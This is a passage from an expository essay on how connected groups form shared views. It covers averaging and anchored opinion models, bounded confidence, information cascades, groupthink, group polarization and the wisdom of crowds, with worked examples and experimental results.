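The result also assumes that everyone starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers networks in which many members start with no view and adopt one from others. Members who start with a view then gain influence if they are close to many who don't, and the consensus may reflect only a fraction of what the members collectively knew.

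Golub and Jackson's condition offers less assurance about values than about factual estimates. Starting values are rarely a shared truth plus independent errors, because people who are close to each other tend to have similar values for similar reasons. Suppose a network has a million members, and the 100,000 who belong to a faction have ten times as many contacts each as the other members. If attention is mutual and each member divides it equally among their contacts, no individual has more than about 0.0005% of the influence, but the faction as a whole has 53%. Such a network could estimate the weight of an ox very accurately and still adopt mostly the faction's values.

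### Members who hold on to their starting views

People who talk to each other for years often continue to disagree, which the DeGroot model cannot explain if they are all connected. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, let outside conditions, such as people's interests and circumstances, keep pulling on their views during the discussion. In the version that Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, use, each member stays anchored to his or her starting view:

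$$x_i(t+1) = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a_i)\,x_i(0).$$

Here $a_i$ is the member's openness to influence, set at one minus the member's self-weight. In the council, everyone's self-weight is 1/2, so everyone's openness is also 1/2. Ana now settles at 0.27, Ben at 0.81 and Cleo at 0.60. They end up closer together than they started, but they never fully agree.

If only some members are stubborn, they can determine the result. Suppose Ana never moves from 0 and the other two average as before. Ben and Cleo will eventually join her at 0, although Ben started with twice Ana's influence. If Cleo also never moves from 0.5, Ben ends up at 0.25, halfway between the two, and his starting view of 1 has no effect.

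Friedkin and Johnsen point out that the same process can therefore produce both conformity and lasting conflict, which sociologists had often explained with rival theories. When everyone is fully open to influence, the process becomes the DeGroot model.

### Members who listen only to similar people

Disagreement can also last because members ignore anyone whose views are too different from theirs. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis and Simulation*, study members who average all the views within a certain distance of their own. This distance is called the confidence bound. Take six members who start at 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9:

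| Confidence bound | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.23, 0.68, 0.80, 0.80 | three at 0.14, three at 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.45, 0.45, 0.68, 0.68 | all six at 0.45 |

With the narrower bound, all six members are at first linked by a chain in which each takes the next one's views seriously. But the two in the middle each have more neighbours on their outer side, so they move apart, and after one round they no longer listen to each other. The group then splits permanently into two clusters. Members of each cluster agree perfectly, and judging by the views they take seriously, they have no reason to suspect that anyone disagrees.

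There are many variants. In one, described in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), members meet in pairs and move towards each other only if their opinions are already close enough. This variant also leads to consensus when the bound is wide and to separate clusters when it is narrow. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, 2026) allows different bounds in the two directions, so a member might listen to people who are somewhat more generous towards the neighbouring towns but not to people who are less generous.

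### What people do in experiments

The anchored model has done well in tests on small groups. Friedkin and colleagues put students into 30 groups of four and gave each group 15 dilemmas about risk, such as how confident one should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff. These questions are close to questions of value, since people can reasonably differ in how much risk they accept. The students wrote down their views privately, discussed the dilemma, and gave their views again. Each student then divided 100 points between themselves and the other members to show whose views had influenced them. The model used the starting views and these points to predict the final views, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the real ones. This strongly supports the model's arithmetic, but it is a weaker test of forecasting because the students assigned the points after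 the discussion.

Influence also built up within the groups. Members who had been more influential on earlier dilemmas were less open to influence on the next one, and this effect grew over the 15 dilemmas. The theory predicts that if this process continued without disruption, one member of nearly every connected group would end up with almost all the influence, even though no rule had given anyone special power. Within 15 dilemmas, the real groups developed lasting but much milder inequalities of influence.

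Bounded confidence has less support. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) points out that the bound is an abstract distance that experimenters cannot easily control. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) instead measured how far people moved after seeing one other person's opinion, using issues without a true answer and a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 89 students, every 10 points of extra distance between the two opinions added about 3 points to the average movement towards the other person. Bounded confidence predicts that this movement drops off at large distances, but it did not.

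In a second experiment, with 100 students, the researchers also tried to make participants dislike their partners, for instance by telling them the partner had betrayed them in a game. This did not drive their opinions away from the partner's. When the researchers did not induce dislike, the relationship between distance and movement was somewhat less linear, but people still moved towards distant opinions on average. The participants could not choose whose opinion they saw, so these experiments do not rule out bounded confidence in ordinary life, where people can avoid those they disagree with.

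In the second experiment, participants kept their own opinion 58% of the time after seeing their partner's. *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* reports a similar figure, almost 60%, and *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* finds that even people who compromise give extra weight to their own first opinion. Both results fit the anchored model better than the DeGroot model. Takács and colleagues also found that a second exposure moved people much less than the first, which is hard to explain with any model that keeps the weights constant.

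Other experiments test whether people average blindly or consider where a view came from. This matters because Ben's view after one round already includes some of Ana's, so when Ana averages again, she partly counts her own view twice. A perfect Bayesian would correct for this. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, placed 665 Indian villagers and 350 Mexican university students in networks of seven. Each person got a hint about which of two possibilities was true, made a guess, and then repeatedly saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again. The results fitted a mix in which 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians and the rest followed the majority of their neighbours.

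People who follow the majority can get stuck in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group whose members each have more links inside it than outside. Once everyone in a clan agrees, outsiders can't outvote them. When clans in their experiments agreed on a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed, villagers kept it 94.6% of the time and students 30.3%. This happens partly because the messages carry so little information. If members can share exact degrees of belief, even simple averaging leads everyone to the truth in large networks where nobody has too many contacts. A link that carries one bit per exchange, like BrainNet's, is therefore riskier in this respect than one that carries more.

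People can sometimes avoid double counting without Bayesian calculations. *Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015) reports a field experiment in which participants kept track of who had originally supplied a piece of information. Linked minds could do the same if they stored their sources, but not if they blended everything into a single number.

Whether a group agrees on moral questions may depend on who is in it and how they talk. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments in which small groups tried to agree on divisive issues. A mediation procedure helped them agree, and people who were highly confident in moderate opinions played an important part. The averaging models suggest why confidence would matter, since a moderate who is easily swayed would soon move away from the middle.

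### Would it be rational to keep averaging?

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in 1981 that members should average their views in this way, with the weights representing respect for one another's expertise. Suppose Ana respects Ben's judgment on some question but disagrees with him. She can resolve this tension by trusting him less or by moving towards his view. If she does neither, Lehrer and Wagner say, she is in effect giving him a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. The same reasoning applies after each round as long as any disagreement remains, so the members should keep averaging until they agree.

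The argument makes a good case for members revising their views once, but a much weaker one for the later rounds, because Ben's new view may reflect only what the others told him, not new evidence. Barry Loewer and Robert Laddaga also objected in 1985 that respecting people's views does not commit anyone to this particular way of taking them into account. Members could, for instance, use a geometric average and reach a different consensus from the same weights.

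Another problem is that influence need not reflect merit. Suppose Ana raises the weight on her own view from 1/2 to 9/10 and lowers the weight on Ben's to 1/10. Her share of the influence rises from 25% to 62.5%, and the consensus falls from 0.625 to about 0.31, even though she has learned nothing and nobody respects her more than before. Ben hadn't earned his original share either. He had it because he was positioned between two people who did not talk to each other.

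Lehrer and Wagner's defenders have a better case when the question has no correct answer. If three friends are choosing a restaurant, the weights can represent how much each cares about pleasing the others, and wanting to agree is a good reason to keep adjusting. If one friend hardly moves, the others may learn that the choice matters a lot to her, perhaps because she is vegan, and reasonably give way.

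This makes stubbornness a rough measure of how strongly someone feels, though a person who doesn't care about her friends' wishes will behave the same way. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart, but minds that can inspect one another's motives might. They could then give way to strong feelings without rewarding indifference to others. The plain averaging rule treats both cases the same.

### What agreement costs

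Members can average whole sets of utilities as well as single numbers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo do this with the utilities that they gave to the park, the library and the car park, using a common scale and the same weights as before:

| | Ana at first | Ben at first | Cleo at first | Everyone in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 9 | 4.75 |
| Library | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Car park | 0 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

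All three now rank the library first, the park second and the car park last. The cycle is gone, and any voting rule that respects unanimity will produce that ranking.

The final column is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, but nobody has justified the weights. Ben's interests count twice as much as Ana's or Cleo's only because of how the three are connected. With equal weights, the park would have won. Ana and Cleo both preferred the park to the library at the start, so a majority has lost its original preference.

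When connected minds average their values, a small minority's view can almost disappear. If 99 of a hundred equally influential people rate slavery 0 (perfectly acceptable) and one rates it 1 (utterly wrong), averaging moves all of them to 0.01. Nobody would then vote or argue against slavery. The consensus also wouldn't reveal that one person had once opposed it, because a hundred people who had all started at 0.01 would look the same.

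A brief disturbance can also shift such a consensus permanently. If one pushes Ben from 0.625 to 0.825, the others pull him back only part of the way, and the whole council settles at 0.725 without having learned anything. Repeated disturbances could move its values far from where they started.

After a temporary push, anchored members would return to 0.27, 0.81 and 0.60, because their starting views continue to pull on them. They would also keep disagreeing, so they would still need a rule for combining their views. On this single scale, majority voting would choose Cleo's 0.60, the median. If they disagreed about several things at once, majority voting could again produce a cycle.

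## When do connected minds copy errors or move to extremes?

When members average their views, nobody ends up outside the group's original range of views. Real groups sometimes do worse, by all adopting an answer that most members had evidence against or by becoming more extreme through discussion. In a cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information, even if they don't care about agreeing with anyone. In groupthink, members value agreement so much that they stop criticising the group's plans. In group polarization, discussion pushes a like-minded group further in the direction it already leaned.

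### Copying the first two speakers

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. It cancels out her own, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. The same is true of everyone who follows, so all 100 people end up at A.

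The second person's choice is sensible for her but harms everyone behind her. If she had followed her own tip, the third person would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and the rest of the queue would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality".

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently reached the same idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and showed that such copying eventually starts under fairly general conditions. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), gives a simpler version of their model. Suppose the council wants to know whether its plot of land floods, and at first thinks the chances are even. Each member has privately read a different old survey, and each survey has a two-in-three chance of being right. The members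 announce their conclusions one after another, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own survey.

The plot is dry, but Ana and Ben have both read mistaken surveys and announce that it floods. Cleo's survey shows that it is dry. Each survey doubles the odds of whatever it supports, so Ana's and Ben's surveys make the odds of flooding 4 to 1, and Cleo's brings them down to 2 to 1. She therefore announces that it floods. Dan knows that Cleo would have announced this whatever her survey showed, so he is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him.

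Copying starts as soon as one answer leads by two. If Ana and Ben disagree, their surveys cancel out and the next two members start afresh. So the outcome depends on the first such pair to agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability $p^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the reliability of a survey. The chance that everyone ends up copying the right answer is therefore

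$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2} = \frac{4/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

One time in five, then, the collective settles on the wrong answer, however many members it has. In the 1992 version, members who find the evidence balanced toss a coin instead of going by their own survey, and the error rate rises to two in seven. Other ways of using the same surveys do much better:

| How the collective decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
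|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 33% |
| Members announce in turn and hear everyone before them | 20% |
| 21 members announce at the same moment, and the majority wins | 6% |
| 101 members vote by secret ballot | 0.03% |

The cascade does so badly because, on average, only 3.6 members reveal anything about their surveys before the copying starts. Keeping the early members apart for a while would therefore help everyone who comes later. Banerjee points out that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to such a rule.

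A well-informed first speaker can also make the collective less accurate. Suppose Ana's survey is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is still right two times in three. Ben now defers to her even when his survey disagrees, so the cascade starts at once and the collective is right 70% of the time instead of 80%.

A cascade can form only when choices are too coarse to reveal the reasons behind them. If Ana and Ben had each stated a probability instead of "floods" or "dry", Cleo could have worked out exactly what they had read, and no cascade would have formed.

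The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which makes it a better guide to facts than to values. A cascade about a moral question could still start if someone reasoned that twenty thoughtful people accept experiments on crabs, so there is probably a good argument for the experiments. But if she knows that the twenty care less about animals than she does, she learns little from their choices about what she would conclude, and she has less reason to copy them.

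### Why cascades break

A cascade can look much stronger than it is. Thousands of members may have announced that the plot floods, but their announcements reflect only two surveys. If the council publishes one more survey of the same quality, indicating that the plot is dry, the odds that it floods fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next member whose own survey says dry will then find the evidence balanced and say so. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with uniformity that comes from punishing deviants or from a wish to fit in, which becomes harder to break as more people join.

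Values that rested on a cascade would therefore be unstable. Even after lasting for years, they could change for everyone in response to very little new information. That information would be a reason to change, but it would hardly have mattered if the members had pooled what they knew at the start.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known laboratory test in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six students took turns guessing which it was. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, heard the earlier guesses, and earned $2 for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible, and some led students to guess the wrong urn.

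Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used sequences of 20 and 40 people in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. The standard theory predicts that practically every sequence of 40 should have settled into a cascade that lasted to the end, but only 8 of 116 did. In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. Later players could therefore learn something about the urn from a break, and when one cascade replaced another, the change was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

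So these people trusted themselves more than they should have in theory, and the group benefited. Weizsaecker (2010) combined 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* and estimated that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. A player who only wanted to be right would do so at any odds above even.

But people with very good information may trust it too little. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some participants signals that were right 18 times in 21, while the people they watched had signals that were right 14 times in 21. The guesses they saw never contained more evidence than about two of the weaker signals, so the well-informed participants should always have trusted their own. Yet when contrary guesses outnumbered supporting ones by four or more, the average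 well-informed participant followed the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had seen nobody else's guesses. In theory, well-informed people break mistaken cascades, so real herds may be harder to stop than the model implies.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Musical taste is a closer parallel to values than the contents of an urn, because it has no right answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website offering free downloads of 48 songs by unknown bands. It attracted 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, over two experiments. In each experiment, about 1,400 participants chose songs without seeing other people's choices. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, and could see how often earlier visitors to their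 own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could in effect watch the same market develop eight times.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among the people who chose independently. The worlds also differed in which songs became hits. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment. In the second, the most downloaded songs were at the top of the list, and both the inequality in songs' popularity and the differences between worlds increased. Still, Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

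This resembles a cascade but isn't quite one. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, so the download counts may have influenced which songs they tried more than which songs they liked. So a collective can end up with different favourites without anyone's taste changing, because its members never considered the same options.

The charts might also have converged if the experiments had run longer. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed the downloads by splitting each world's into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half was closer to the independent listeners' ranking. In the first experiment, the average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as would be expected without any social influence. In the second, where the list favoured already popular songs, it rose only from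 0.57 to 0.66.

Van de Rijt's explanation is that an inferior option can keep its lead only if the share of people who choose it now is at least as large as the share who chose it before. Suppose 15% of people would choose it if left alone, but by chance 95% of the early visitors did. If later visitors go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. That lowers its overall share, so the next visitors feel less pressure to choose it, and its lead eventually disappears. In van de Rijt's own experiment, visitors chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, song fragments and election candidates, after the experimenter had made the less preferred option look popular. The sequences of visitors were longer than in earlier studies, and the preferred option ended up ahead every time.

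False information can still do harm while a group is correcting it. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the music chart partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The best songs began to recover, but the link between a song's appeal and its success weakened, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

In all these experiments, correction depended on a steady supply of newcomers whose tastes the crowd had not yet shaped. A permanently connected collective would have no newcomers. Its members could correct an early error only if they kept some of their original preferences, as the anchored members of the Friedkin–Johnsen model do.

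### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that capable officials sometimes make disastrous decisions together because close-knit groups can come to value unanimity so highly that they stop examining their plans realistically. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when the Kennedy administration landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, had written to the president opposing the plan but said little against it in meetings. Janis found the same pattern in the American failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the escalation of the Vietnam War and, in the book's 1982 revision, the Watergate cover-up.

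Janis named three kinds of causes:

- Cohesion: the members like one another and want to stay in the group. Janis thought this was the main cause, though not enough without the others.
- Faulty organisation: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader promotes a favourite plan, it has no method for comparing options, or its members all have similar backgrounds.
- Stress: the group faces a threat and sees little hope of a better plan than the leader's, perhaps after a recent failure.

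He also listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable and assume the group is moral. They explain away warnings and dismiss their opponents as evil or stupid. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement, and pressure anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves to protect the leader from unwelcome information.

The theory became famous long before anyone tested it properly. Janis mostly chose cases he already knew had ended badly, and signs of poor thinking are easy to find in a decision after it has failed. In an early laboratory test in 1977, Matie Flowers had teams of friends and teams of strangers work on a crisis at a school. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own view. Whether the members were friends made no clear difference.

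Historical evidence gave a similar result. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters describe government decisions, including Janis's cases, using a standard set of statements about how groups behave. Groups with faulty leadership and procedures showed more symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not predict these symptoms. A review by Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) found that cohesion based on members liking one another tended to worsen groups' decisions, at least when other causes of groupthink, such as a directive leader, were also present. Cohesion based on commitment to the task tended to improve decisions.

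Janis's own most favourable comparison also counts against cohesion as an explanation for groupthink. He praised how the Kennedy administration handled the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs. Many of the same people took part, and they knew one another by then, but Kennedy had changed the procedure. He asked his advisers to challenge one another, brought in outside experts and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely.

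Other critics doubt that groupthink explains some of the fiascos. Roderick Kramer (1998) used later evidence, including declassified records, to argue that Kennedy and Johnson were often weighing how they would look politically at home. Robert Baron (2005) accepts that the symptoms are real but thinks they are far too common to depend on the special causes Janis proposed. People in ordinary groups of near strangers also censor themselves and play down objections.

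A more modest theory survives, in which leaders who announce their preference early tend to narrow the discussion, and people often hide their doubts if they think they are alone. Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s show how much it matters whether people think they are alone. Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several actors give the same obviously wrong answer. They went along with it 37% of the time, but as van de Rijt notes, this fell to 9% when one other person gave the right answer. The participants had no bond with the actors, so they can't have conformed to protect a close-knit group.

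### Like-minded groups that become more extreme

In 1961, James Stoner, a student at MIT, asked management students how much risk people should take in a dozen imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. The students had to state the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to move. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, they generally accepted more risk, although most people had expected groups to compromise. They kept to the riskier answers when they gave their views privately again.

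Psychologists called this the "risky shift" until they noticed that groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, usually those where the members already leaned towards caution. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that the effect extended beyond risk. French secondary-school students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after a discussion, and their negative view of Americans became more negative. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) sorted American high-school students by their racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues with similar students. The gap between the more and less prejudiced groups widened.

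There are two main explanations. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that people are responding to new arguments. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all lean towards helping the neighbouring towns. Each knows two arguments in favour, which the others haven't heard, and all three know the same argument against:

| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member before discussion | 2 | 1 | +1 |
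| Each member after discussion | 6 | 1 | +5 |

All three become more strongly in favour, although nobody has said anything false or pressured anyone. If they had all known the same arguments beforehand, the discussion would not have changed their views.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as at least as generous, daring or loyal as those around them. Someone who thought she was unusually generous learns in the discussion that the others are just as generous, and she moves further to stay ahead. If this explanation is right, people should shift after learning one another's positions, even without hearing any reasons. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt found such a shift in 1967, though it was smaller than the one after a full discussion. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes operate and that persuasive arguments usually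 have the larger effect.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) tested how discussion changes political opinions. They brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and formed ten groups, each from one city. The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions. On all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

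The study was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, but a much larger one also found movement towards extremes. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. When jurors rated how severely a company deserved punishment, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. When they set damages in dollars, the jury's award was typically higher than its median member had wanted before the discussion. The researchers suggested that a larger award is easier to argue for than a smaller one. In that case, discussion could also push a group towards whichever side has the better rhetoric.

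### Who is in the room, and who runs the meeting

Discussion doesn't always make a group more extreme. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) formed groups of two equal factions with opposite views, and the factions moved towards each other. Their theory predicts this, because most arguments that are new to a member of such a group come from the other side. Deliberative Polls also have mixed membership, and in most of them the participants' first choices became more scattered.

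Those polls also had trained moderators and balanced briefing materials, so we can't tell from them which feature made the difference. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) separated the effect of procedure from that of mixed membership by asking groups of like-minded Finns to discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, but groups with a moderator and rules about listening and giving reasons did not. The study covered one issue in one country, but it suggests that good procedure can partly make up for one-sided membership.

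Designers of a linked collective could build rules for discussion into the link, but membership would probably be harder to control. If people choose their own collective, they will probably join others who already agree with them, as most people do with friends and political parties.

### Would it help to see one another's evidence?

Cascades don't require a close relationship, only that people see earlier choices. But a mistaken cascade lasts only if members respond strongly to those choices, and most people in the experiments did not respond strongly enough. Tight coupling could make members respond more strongly, allowing mistaken cascades to last. If the link also carries the evidence behind the choices, though, a cascade should disappear. The 101st council member would then see all the earlier surveys and would be wrong about once in 3,700 cases instead of once in five.

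People may need help to use the evidence well. In one of March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments, participants saw other people's signals rather than their guesses. Participants with strong signals of their own still gave in too easily, even when the incentive to trust themselves was 1.4 times as strong as the incentive to switch. A computer could weigh the signals for them if it knew which ones were independent.

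Janis thought that tight coupling was the main cause of groupthink, but later tests found that leaders and procedures mattered more. Shared evidence would prevent some of the symptoms. With it, everyone at the Bay of Pigs meetings would have known about Schlesinger's objections, and nobody could have mistaken his silence for agreement. But members who badly want a plan to succeed can explain away evidence they all see, and may never look for evidence none of them has, so they would still need to ask outsiders for criticism.

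Polarization needs the least coupling of the three, since strangers can polarize in a single short discussion. It would also be the most likely to persist when members have full access to one another's evidence. If persuasive arguments cause it, sharing every argument moves Ana, Ben and Cleo from +1 to +5. If social comparison causes it, evidence doesn't matter, and members who can always see where the others stand can keep trying to go further than them.

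Sometimes, though, a group is right to become more extreme. Suppose five members each start from even odds and come to think a claim is twice as likely to be true as false. If each relies on independent evidence, their combined evidence makes the odds 32 to 1, and all five should become much more confident. If they all rely on the same report, the odds are still 2 to 1. Members can tell these cases apart if they can trace the evidence to its source, but not if they see only one another's conclusions.

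Even then, they would need to know what people outside the collective have found. Suppose a hundred people each hold one independent piece of evidence, all equally strong. Fifty pieces support a claim and fifty count against it, so together they cancel out. If only the fifty people whose evidence led them to believe the claim link their minds, the collective will have fifty independent reasons to believe it and none to doubt it.

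## Does connection spoil the wisdom of crowds?

A large group can be far more accurate than its members, an effect researchers call the wisdom of crowds. In the flood example, a secret ballot of 101 council members would almost never be wrong, although their individual surveys often were. Experiments suggest that contact between members can improve a crowd's accuracy or ruin it, depending mainly on who influences whom and what they tell one another. This matters for closely linked minds, which do not judge independently, because many have assumed that the wisdom of crowds requires independence.

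### Why crowds can be accurate

For yes-or-no questions, the classic explanation is Condorcet's jury theorem, which he published in 1785 along with his paradox. Suppose an odd number $n$ of members vote on a question that has a correct answer, and each member independently has a probability $p$ of being right. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

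If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards zero:

| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Crowds can also be good at estimating numbers. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that nearly 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock fair, and that their median guess was within 1% of the truth. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, give the exact relationship. If $x_i$ is member $i$'s guess, $\bar{x}$ is the mean guess and $\theta$ is the truth, then

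$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the variance of their guesses. Suppose there are 10 trees on the council's plot, and Ana guesses 6, Ben 9 and Cleo 18. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. Their diversity is 26. The mean guess is 11, and its squared error is $27 - 26 = 1$. The mean is as accurate as the guess of Ben, the best guesser, and the council can compute it without knowing who the best guesser is.

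More diversity does not always make a crowd more accurate, because changing a guess usually changes the members' average error as well as their diversity. If Cleo had guessed 24, diversity would have risen to 62, but the average error would have risen to 71 and the crowd's error to 9. A crowd can also lose diversity without becoming less accurate. If all three members adopted the mean guess of 11, diversity would fall to zero and the average error would fall from 27 to 1, while the crowd's error would stay at 1.

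### A thousand members who count as five

Large numbers help much less when members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each guess has variance $\sigma^2$ around the truth, and the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean guess is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

The mean of $m$ independent guesses would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent guesses that the crowd is worth:

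$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

However large the crowd becomes, $m$ never exceeds $1/r$:

| Correlation between errors | 10 members are worth | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

So if the correlation is 0.2, adding another 900 members to the first hundred barely improves the crowd's accuracy. Real crowds may do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that members' errors are zero on average. If members tend to guess too low, the crowd's estimate will also be too low, whatever its size.

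Correlated mistakes can even make a crowd less accurate than its individual members. Suppose everyone knows the answers to the same 40% of the questions, but the rest are so misleading that each member has only a one-in-three chance of getting each one right. Each member is then right 60% of the time. The majority vote of a very large crowd, however, is wrong on nearly all the misleading questions, so it is right only about 40% of the time.

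Members' errors can be correlated even if the members have never been in contact, for example because they read the same newspaper or went to the same school. Copies of one AI model probably make many of the same mistakes before they exchange any messages. Contact can increase the correlation, but it can also correct mistakes, so its overall effect has to be measured.

### Seeing other people's guesses

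Lorenz and colleagues tested a very mild form of contact. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students estimated each answer five times in a row and earned money for every estimate close to the truth, so they gained nothing just by agreeing. For two questions, they did not see the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the other two, they saw everyone's estimates.

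The groups' first estimates were fairly accurate when averaged in the right way. Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006. The ordinary mean of the students' first estimates was 838, because a few people guessed far too high, but the geometric mean was 174. When students saw others' estimates, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's geometric mean did not become significantly more accurate. When the researchers ranked each group's 12 estimates, the true answer typically ended up about one place further from the middle than before. Someone who consulted such a group would see close agreement and might wrongly conclude that the answer lay within the narrow range of estimates.

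A larger experiment, published by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017, gave a more hopeful result. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them questions such as how many sweets were in a jar. Participants made one estimate alone and then revised it twice. Most were in networks of 40 people and saw their contacts' average estimate before each revision. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while each centralised network had a hub, a randomly chosen person with many more contacts than anyone else.

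| Type of group | Change in spread of estimates | Change in error of the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | −3% | no significant change |
| Decentralised | −43% | −10% |
| Centralised, hub's estimate pulls towards the truth | −42% in all centralised networks | −43% |
| Centralised, hub's estimate pulls away from the truth | as above | +19% |

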